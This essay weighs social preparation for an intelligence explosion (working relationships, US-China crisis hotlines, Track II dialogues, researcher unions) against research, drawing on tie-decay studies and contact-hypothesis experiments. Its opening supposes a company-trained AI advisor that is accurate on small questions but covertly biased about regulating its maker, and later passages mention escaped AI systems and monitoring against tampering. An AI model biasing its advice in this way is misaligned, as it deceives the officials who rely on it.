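An AI advisor that is accurate on small questions may still be disloyal on large ones. A company could build an advisor that was honest about grain prices and elections but biased about whether to regulate the company. The advisor's record would look perfect until regulation came up, just as a rival may cooperate until the stakes are high enough. Officials would need to know who trained the system and who could alter it, and a foreign government would need even more reassurance. Independent testers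 could help, but only if both sides trusted them.

### How far the claim holds

Almost by definition, no advisor, human or AI, can supply consent or accountability, because advice about what people would accept is different from their acceptance. But AI could still help people decide sooner. For example, a town council can vote in an evening once it has a proposal and believes what it has heard, and AI could make the months of preparation before the vote much shorter.

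The claim is weakest for trust between rivals. An AI advisor can't supply this trust either, but AI systems that monitor and enforce agreements might make much of it unnecessary. A government would want much stronger assurance before giving such a system authority over its weapons than before consulting an advisor, because it couldn't ignore the system's decisions as it can ignore bad advice.

If enforcement by AI works, years spent persuading rival governments to think well of each other may prove unnecessary. It would be more useful early on for their engineers to test monitoring systems together, on agreements where a failure would do little harm. Governments could also use AI mediators in local planning disputes now, with people free to reject the results, so that citizens have some experience of them before a national emergency. Later AI could improve the technology in both cases, but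 it couldn't retroactively give people years of experience with it.

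## Whether relationships last until they are needed

The obsolescence objection was originally that later AI will redo today's research better. It has less force against social preparation, because an AI system can't redo ten years of kept promises. But relationships can also lose their value for reasons unrelated to AI. Two people may drift apart, one of them may leave office, or a government may order its officials not to answer calls. If most relationships built in 2026 lapse by 2031, someone who expects to need them in 2031 gains little by starting now.

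### How fast working relationships fade

The most alarming figures come from *Bridge Decay* (2002), in which the sociologist Ronald Burt used four years of data on the working contacts of bankers in one large organisation. Burt reported that nine in ten bridges, which are relationships between people who have no other contacts in common, were gone a year later. A contact between officials of rival governments, or between an AI safety group and a farmers' union, is usually a bridge.

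Burt's explanation, as Dahlander and McFarland describe it in *Ties That Last* (2013), is that bridges require more negotiation between people with different interests and that fewer people share the work of maintaining them. Two colleagues with five friends in common, by contrast, will keep running into each other even if they make no effort.

The table shows how different rates of loss would affect someone who makes ten new contacts every year. Only the 90% rate comes from Burt.

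| Contacts lost each year | Share left after three years | Total after ten years of making ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 11 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 20 |
| 20% | 51% | 45 |

Someone who makes ten new contacts a year and loses them at Burt's rate, about 90% a year, would have 11 after ten years. Starting in the final year would leave them with ten, so starting early adds almost nothing. If they lost 20% a year instead, the nine earlier years would add about 35 contacts.

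A constant yearly loss of 90% is too pessimistic, though. *Losing Touch*, a study of professionals who had just won promotion, summarises an earlier paper in which Burt found that bankers lost new relationships fastest. Strong relationships lasted longer, as did those with prominent people, with colleagues in the same division, and with people whom the banker also knew through others. Bankers with more experience of bridges kept more of them. If the yearly loss fell from 90% to 50% and then to 20% (the last two figures are invented), only 4% of contacts would survive three years, though that is forty times as many as at the constant rate. Bankers may also stop working with someone because a deal has closed, so a bridge can disappear from the data without any falling-out.

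Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Investigating and Modeling the Dynamics of Long Ties* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tracked calls and texts for two years. For each pair of people in contact, it counted the steps needed to connect them through other people. Pairs six or more steps apart were the most likely to stay in touch, slightly ahead of pairs with a mutual friend. Pairs three or four steps apart lost touch fastest. New relationships between people many steps apart began with fewer calls than other new relationships, yet were the most likely to last.

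Lyu and colleagues think people work harder to keep distant contacts because these contacts offer information or skills that nobody closer can. But in phone records, a call to a sister in another city looks much like a call to a business partner, and sisters tend to stay in touch. Burt's bankers are probably the better comparison for officials, whose reason for talking can disappear when their jobs change. The phone data still suggest that bridges need not fade quickly if both people keep finding them useful.

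People can also design contacts to last. In 15 years of research collaborations at Stanford University, Dahlander and McFarland found that strangers tended to choose partners with desirable and matching traits, but whether they kept collaborating depended more on the quality of the relationship and what they had been through together. This suggests that a joint task, such as writing a glossary, would do more to sustain contacts than another reception. *Losing Touch*, which followed 68 people through their first 18 months in a new role, found that they were less likely to drop contacts they trusted, especially those who also knew their other contacts. A dialogue between two teams should last longer than a friendship between two individuals, because any two people in the dialogue have many acquaintances in common.

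Losing touch may not destroy a relationship, either. In *Dormant Ties*, Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011) had executives on business courses ask former contacts for advice on an important work project. In one experiment, 224 executives contacted people they had not spoken to for at least three years, according to The Art Of's *Why Your Old Friends Are Your Most Powerful Connections*. The advice compared favourably with advice from current contacts, and trust remained where the relationship had once been strong.

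But the executives chose people they expected to be helpful, and asked only for advice. *The Reconnection Process*, which combined fieldwork in Italy's textile industry with an experiment on American workers, found that attempts to revive an old relationship can fail, "sometimes dramatically". This happened when people did not refresh the relationship and so were unsure where they stood with each other. An official who calls an old counterpart about an escaped AI system won't have much time to refresh the relationship first.

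### Calls that nobody answered

A contact who is still in office may not be free to talk. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane landed at a Chinese base, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

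The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific. He told The Wire China that the Chinese foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls. Almost 12 hours passed before an assistant minister met him.

Darryl Johnson, who helped run the response from the State Department, described the crisis in an interview published by ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Some of the delay was logistical. It was a Sunday morning, the ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and Johnson heard later that most of China's leaders had been out planting trees for Arbor Day.

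Other delays had more to do with who was allowed to decide. The foreign ministry promised the Americans access to the crew, but the military did not grant it until late on 3 April. When President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, the talks almost stopped. Qian Qichen, a senior Chinese official whom the Americans often dealt with, had gone too and was "not available" to speak to Colin Powell, the secretary of state. The Americans could not reach him even though they had not lost the relationship through neglect or turnover.

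Johnson did use one personal relationship, inviting a Chinese diplomat in Washington whom he knew well and respected to a meeting without notetakers, where he urged a settlement within a week. The diplomat replied that the US was to blame and should apologise. Jiang returned on about 9 April, and within roughly two days the governments had agreed on a letter of regret. The private meeting may have helped Beijing understand what Washington would accept, but the decision still had to wait for Jiang.

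Accounts differ on whether President George W. Bush also tried to reach Jiang. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* said that Bush tried 12 times without getting through. But according to a Digital Journal report from the time, Bush and his aides decided that a call would be premature. Cole (2001), in *China*, reported that Bush credited the crew's release to his decision not to call, because it kept Jiang from seeming to give in to pressure.

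American calls to China had gone unanswered before this crisis. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Clinton's call and suspended military contacts, according to War on the Rocks. In 2008 the two countries agreed to set up a military hotline, but according to Fortune (2023), one capital requests a call and the other has at least 48 hours to respond. Kristen Gunness, a policy analyst, recalled that no one answered when Americans tried to call during an incident in March 2009.

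The clearest case came in February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the US. Ratner (2023) told the Senate that the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, and that China declined. A Chinese spokesman said the US had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks (The Washington Times, 2023), so the refusal was deliberate and not the result of a technical failure.

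RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, gives three reasons why Beijing may refuse. Chinese officials have little freedom to act without their leaders' approval. Discussing safety near China's coast could look like accepting that American forces belong there. And Chinese military writing describes crises as something to exploit for political ends, so taking a call early could look like giving in. Friendlier relations between individual officials wouldn't remove any of these reasons.

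Turnover adds to the problem, but its effects are hard to separate from those of politics. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), US defence secretary Lloyd Austin reportedly tried three times in 2021 to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang and failed, although an earlier defence secretary, James Mattis, had met Xu only three years before. Chinese media accused Austin of ignoring protocol. Xu was still in office, so the relationship may have ended because Mattis left. But relations between the countries had also worsened, and Mattis might have done no better.

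Having more contacts protects against turnover much better than against a ban on contact. If each contact has a 51% chance of lasting three years, four of them give a 94% chance that at least one is still there. If leaders also forbid all contact in half of crises (an invented figure), the chance that anyone answers falls to 47%. Even a hundred contacts would raise it only to 50%, because the ban applies to all of them at once.

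This is a serious problem for the planned AI incident channel. But a warning, unlike a phone call, can be useful even if nobody replies. A government that refuses to discuss an accident could still read a notice about it and tell its own forces to wait.

### The expiring influence of AI researchers

Some relationships lose their value because one side no longer needs the other. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to leave, because companies depend on their work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists", whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain red lines. They would need to organise soon, because most of their influence will disappear once AI can do AI research and development.

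OpenAI's staff showed how much influence employees can have in November 2023, when the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. But they were supporting a popular leader, and many owned stakes whose value depended on the company surviving. In June 2024, only 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public call for better protection for people who warn about AI risks. Some of those who didn't sign may have agreed but feared losing their jobs, and a union could reduce that fear.

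OpenAI estimates that its agents already succeed at nearly half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will start to improve itself within one or two years. If it does, a union that takes three years to organise would probably come too late.

Researchers' influence might grow before it collapses. Suppose a researcher directs agents that produce three times as much useful work as she does alone. If she leaves and nobody else can direct them, the company loses four people's work instead of one. Once an AI system can direct the agents, the company loses very little if she leaves. Researchers who judge their influence by how much their employer seems to need them might therefore wait too long to act.

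The harder problem is turning temporary influence into something that lasts. A company could promise its staff never to cross a certain line and then break the promise once it can replace them, much as the winner of an AI race could break a promise to share power. Researchers would do better to use their influence to get safeguards that outsiders can enforce, such as a law or a contract that gives an independent inspector access.

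MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a clear "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. Staff could bargain now for outside scrutiny to begin at that point, when the company would still need people to do the other half of the work.

### Agreements and offices that outlast people

One could reply that treaties, offices and routines stay even when friendships fade and officials leave, and there is good evidence for this. The Outer Space Treaty has outlasted the careers of the people who negotiated it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 remained in force for a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the long gap in official talks on AI.

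However, these are the agreements that people remember, and the record of American and Chinese military agreements is less encouraging. The United States and China set up arrangements for avoiding accidents at sea in 1998 and 2014, but by 2021 the Carnegie Endowment was discussing whether the two countries could reopen them. CSIS's *Don't Blink* describes military contacts that often follow the state of the wider relationship, so they tend to weaken when the danger grows. The 2008 hotline agreement was still in place when China declined Austin's call. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002 because an American president chose to withdraw from it.

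Whether an agreement needs a fresh decision each time seems to matter a great deal. The hotline worked only if a Chinese leader chose to answer during a crisis, when answering was politically hardest. A limit on weapons, by contrast, stays in force until a government acts to break or cancel it. Governments could make an incident channel work the same way by authorising duty officers in advance to send and acknowledge standard warnings. Staying silent would then require an order from above. A leader could still give that order, but a busy or undecided one probably wouldn't.

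An office can also preserve some of what its staff have learned about the other side. Old messages show how a counterpart behaved in the last incident, and a new official can meet that counterpart before the predecessor leaves. But an office can't pass on everything. The Chinese diplomat who was willing to meet Johnson without notetakers might not have agreed to do the same with a successor he had never met.

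### How research loses its value

A research finding needs much less upkeep than a relationship. A good paper on how to detect secret AI training remains available after its author changes jobs or a foreign ministry reassigns its diplomats. It loses value mainly when circumstances change or when a person or an AI system produces something better.

The two kinds of loss can be compared for a need that arises in five years. As before, research with a chance p of obsolescence keeps roughly 1 − p of its value. A relationship that has a chance d of ending each year keeps (1 − d)⁵. The two are equal when

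d = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/5)

If research has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete, a relationship holds its value better only if its yearly risk of ending is below 13%. If the chance is 90%, the limit rises to 37%. The yearly risk for Burt's bridges is far above both limits. A relationship with a 20% yearly risk meets the second limit but not the first, and a treaty with a 2% yearly risk, which would keep 90% of its value, meets both. These limits favor social preparation because they leave out the chance that AI that could monitor and enforce agreements might make some relationships unnecessary too.

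If capable AI is slow to arrive, research stays useful for longer, but relationships have more time to lapse. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 15 years therefore has more reason to work on laws and institutions than on getting to know particular officials, while someone who expects one in two years can rely more on the people now in office.

People can renew a relationship, unlike research that AI has overtaken, but renewal takes time every year. Suppose a contact takes 50 hours to build and 20 hours a year to maintain. Building it five years early then takes 150 hours instead of 50. If everyone knew when the crisis would come, they could save time by waiting until shortly before it. The extra 100 hours are worth spending when nobody knows the date, as was true for the Soviet and American scientists who made contact in 1983.

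## Whether anyone can tell that the work is succeeding

Someone who spends 20 hours a year keeping up a contact needs some way to tell whether the contact will be useful in a crisis. According to the no-feedback objection, people can't steer work on distant problems because they can't see whether it is making progress. This objection began as a criticism of research, but it would apply equally to a dialogue or coalition that could run for ten years without anyone learning whether it worked.

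Three kinds of evidence are available. Activity, such as meetings held and officials briefed, is easy to count, but people can meet often without achieving anything. Intermediate results, such as a shared text, a vote won or a call answered in a drill, are stronger evidence because somebody had to agree to something or do something. The final result, how people behave in the crisis itself, matters most, but it usually comes too late for anyone to change their approach.

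### Testing a hotline

On 30 August 1963 the United States sent its first message over the new hotline to Moscow. The message was the "quick brown fox" typing sentence followed by the ten digits, which tested every letter and number key on the teletype machine (the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*). Operators have tested the system every hour since then (*In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*). The Pentagon often sent baseball scores, while the Kremlin preferred passages from Russian classics (eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*).

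The two governments first used the line officially in an international crisis in 1967, after roughly 33,000 hourly tests. If every one succeeded, the operators could be 95% confident that the equipment failed less than once in 11,000 attempts. Few other parts of diplomacy get feedback this good. But the tests cover only the machines and the people running them, not whether a leader would send an honest message during a war scare, or believe one.

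After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US set up a line to Russian commanders to avoid accidental clashes. A Pentagon spokesman said the line worked, citing a test in which the Russians "did pick up the other end", according to The Independent's *Hello?*. The test showed at least that Russian commanders were willing to answer when nothing was at stake.

A crisis exercise can test decisions as well as equipment. Officials could simulate an AI system's escape, send a warning on a Sunday morning and time how long it took to reach someone who could order forces to wait. This would probably have exposed some of the problems of 2001, when China's foreign ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre. It would not have shown whether China's leaders would take a call after a collision, because a government that expects to refuse calls in a crisis has no reason to refuse them in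 a drill.

Drills are better at finding crisis channels that would fail than at confirming ones that would work. Suppose that a channel that would work in a crisis passes 95% of drills, and one that would fail passes 70% (both figures are invented). Someone who starts out 50% confident in a channel should rise only to 58% after a pass, but should fall to about 14% after a failure. Governments could learn more by using the AI incident channel to report small real accidents, because this would also test whether they are willing to admit embarrassing failures.

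### Three successes out of three

Suppose a channel works in three real crises out of three. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is p³. At a success rate of 37% that chance is about 5%, so three successes can't rule out a rate as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence. For n successes in a row, the lowest rate that remains compatible with the record is

0.05^(1/n)

| Crises, all handled successfully | Lowest success rate still compatible with the record |
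|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

With one serious crisis every five years, it would take 150 years to reach the last row.

The 37% is the bottom of a range, not the best guess. Someone who started out treating every success rate as equally likely would estimate 80% after three successes. But the calculation assumes that crises are alike and independent, which makes the record look more informative than it is. Three successful calls about ships would be weak evidence that a call about an AI system neither government understood would succeed.

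American calls to China went unanswered, at least at first, in the incidents of 1999, 2001, 2009 and 2023. If those four were a fair sample, the same arithmetic would rule out a success rate above 53%. They probably aren't, because people are more likely to write about failed calls than routine ones.

Even when the outcome is good, it is hard to tell whether the work caused it. The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline in 1967 and did not go to war with each other, but they might have avoided war without it.

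### What evaluations of unofficial talks could measure

Funders of Track II talks can't wait for a series of crises to judge whether the talks work, so they look at intermediate results. Slim (2010), in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, evaluated 14 meetings between influential Americans and Iranians, whose governments had no diplomatic relations. Slim was an adviser at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which supported the talks. Slim used the meeting reports and 11 interviews to compare what happened with the organisers' stated aims, which included opening a channel, building trust within the group, and getting its ideas to decision-makers in both countries.

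The dialogue met several of these aims. The Iranians were at first very reluctant to put anything in writing, but by August 2005 the two teams had agreed on a joint paper about how their governments might deal with each other. Participants on both sides said they had come to trust one another. The Americans also told officials in Washington, who thought Iran's government was about to collapse, that it would last. This was at least one judgement from the dialogue that people could check, and the government was still in power when Slim wrote.

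That summer Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became Iran's president, and the Iranian participants lost much of their access to decision-makers. They tried to recruit prominent conservatives, but none joined. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organisers that his government had suspended all Track II activities. Half of the 14 meetings took place after Ahmadinejad took office. Judged by the trust among its participants, the dialogue would have seemed to be doing well just as it lost its access to the Iranian government.

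Still, the organisers could see that loss within months, which is evidence against the objection that this work gives no feedback. They had more trouble deciding what to do about the loss. Slim recommends that funders keep asking whether participants still have influence, whether they are producing new ideas, and whether those ideas reach officials. Slim also warns that a funder who joins a dialogue may find it hard to stop paying for it, and the Fund had both helped run this one and taken part in it. There was also a reasonable case for patience, and one interviewee wanted to keep the arrangements in place in case Iranian politics changed.

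Comparing many dialogues is of limited help, because a well-run dialogue in a bad political climate can look worse than a mediocre one in a good climate. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye (2007) examined whether talks on regional security in the Middle East and South Asia had led participants to think about security more cooperatively, and whether their ideas had reached the public or influenced official policy. The South Asian talks were somewhat more effective, but the stalled Arab–Israeli peace process had held back the Middle Eastern ones.

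Later work has not solved this problem. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) is a review of the evidence written for the United States Institute of Peace, which had earlier commissioned a study of more than 100 dialogue projects it had funded. The review still describes some of the evidence as "dubious" and says that there is none for some aspects of effectiveness. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* explains that dialogues differ too much for a standard test, and proposes taking repeated snapshots of each one to see how it changes. This would help organisers notice a loss of access like the one in the Iranian case, but it wouldn't show what the governments would have done without the talks.

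Secrecy makes that question even harder to answer. Officials can safely borrow ideas from such talks because the talks are deniable, but that also gives them good reason not to say where the ideas came from.

A funder also learns little from long periods without results if successes are rare and large. Suppose a good dialogue has a 5% chance each year of producing something important, and a useless one has no chance. About 77% of good dialogues will produce nothing important in their first five years. A funder who was 50% confident at the start that a dialogue was good should still be about 44% confident after five years without an important result. That change is too small to settle whether to continue, and in an intelligence explosion the funder may not get another five years.

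### Friendly meetings that change little

Some organisers cite research on contact between groups to support their work. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the backing of authority. Pettigrew and Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and concluded that there was "little need to demonstrate further" that contact generally reduces prejudice.

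Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found that only eight of those studies had assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Random assignment matters because people who are less prejudiced to begin with may seek out more contact. Measuring after only a day also reveals little about whether the effect lasts.

With newer work added, Paluck and colleagues found 27 experiments that met both conditions. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to make a typical person less prejudiced than about 65% of those who had no such contact. But the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Three experiments had a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit in advance to how they will analyse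 the data. Their average effect was 0.016, compared with 0.451 for the rest. No experiment on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25, so we can learn very little from this research about ministers and generals.

Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but a larger set has since supported the same conclusion. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2024) collected 34 experiments whose researchers had registered their main outcomes beforehand, with 35,391 participants in 20 countries. In the 22 that separated the effect of contact from that of other help, such as job training, the average effect was about 0.05 standard deviations. That would raise the share of favourable answers to a yes-or-no question from 50% to about 53%.

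The effect seemed larger on how people treated those they had met (0.16) than on how they treated the other group in general (0.03), although the first estimate comes from only six experiments and the true effect could be zero. In one of these experiments, researchers placed Iraqi Christians in football teams that were either all Christian or mixed with Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, those from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But the researchers did not detect an effect away from football, such as on visits to a mixed social event.

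Similarly, the participants in the Iranian dialogue came to trust one another, but this did not make Iran's new government trust the United States. The comparison has limits, because governments may disagree over real interests rather than prejudice. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* gives this as one reason not to rely on the contact research, even though Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has supported several such dialogues. The paper also calls many public claims about how the talks work "extremely fuzzy".

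Surveys of participants' feelings can also make a programme look more successful than it was. Lowe describes a 12-week support programme for young people in Lebanon, in which some Lebanese and Syrians attended mixed classes. Two weeks after the classes ended, participants from mixed classes expressed less prejudice in a questionnaire than those from separate classes, but they were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture.

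Greater trust isn't always the right goal. Founders Pledge points out that a dialogue can reveal that the other side is dishonest, which is valuable to know. An evaluation that counted only increases in trust would record such a dialogue as a failure.

A better test would be whether participants understand the other side more accurately. Before each round, they could estimate the chance that the other government would take certain steps in the next year, such as reporting an AI accident. The organisers could then compare the participants' accuracy with that of similar experts who had not taken part. If participants made better forecasts, they would have learned something, whether or not they had come to like each other. They might still have no influence on their own government, so organisers would need to track their access to it separately.

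### Does research get better feedback?

Research is easier to evaluate in some ways. Outsiders can check a published argument without access to private meetings, as forum commenters did with Lizka's essay. Researchers can also score forecasts and try out ideas on near-term cases. For example, to test a method for detecting secret AI training, one team can hide a training run and another can use the method to look for it.

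The contact research shows that outside checking can work well, but slowly. Critics took more than a decade to establish that the confident conclusion of 2006 rested on very few good experiments. They could do so because the studies were public, and Paluck and colleagues published their own data for others to check. The detailed reports of the Iranian dialogue remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check the evaluation in the same way.

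Campaigns for laws get quicker and clearer feedback than most research. A theory of moral status for AI can seem promising for years, but the sponsors of California's first bill learned in one day that it had failed and what the governor objected to. Vote counts can still be misleading, because a coalition can win more votes by asking for less, as happened with California's weaker second bill. Its members could guard against this by writing down the least that would count as success before negotiations begin, much as researchers write a pre-analysis plan before an experiment.

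The table sets out what people could learn from several kinds of work while they still had time to change it.

| Work | What people can learn early | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a law | Votes, amendments, and which partners return after a defeat | Whether the law will prevent a disaster |
| Incident channel | Speed and errors in drills, and whether governments report small accidents | Whether leaders will use it when doing so is costly |
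| Unofficial dialogue | Access to officials, joint texts, and accuracy of forecasts about the other side | Whether governments act differently because of it |
| Legitimacy of a new regulator | Whether the losers accept its minor decisions | Whether they will accept a very costly one |
| Research on monitoring | Whether a method catches violations that testers have hidden | Whether it will catch a determined government |
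| Philosophy of AI moral status | Errors and contradictions that critics find | Whether the theory is right |

The no-feedback objection is therefore weakest against campaigns for laws and the technical side of hotlines and monitoring. It is stronger against unofficial dialogues, whose organisers can spot some failures early but struggle to recognise success. Whether work is "social" or "intellectual" doesn't predict very well how clear the feedback will be. A vote in a legislature and a test of a monitoring method both give much clearer feedback than a friendly dinner between diplomats or a debate about moral status.

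Some kinds of social preparation provide almost no direct feedback on whether they are working. Nobody can test in advance whether the winner of an AI race would keep its promise to share power, because no earlier situation offers the same reward for breaking it. Negotiators can test parts of such a deal, such as whether inspectors can get into a data centre or whether a monitoring system raises the alarm when someone tampers with it. They would learn from a failed test that the design needs changing, but even if every test passed, they still wouldn't know whether the winner would keep its promise.
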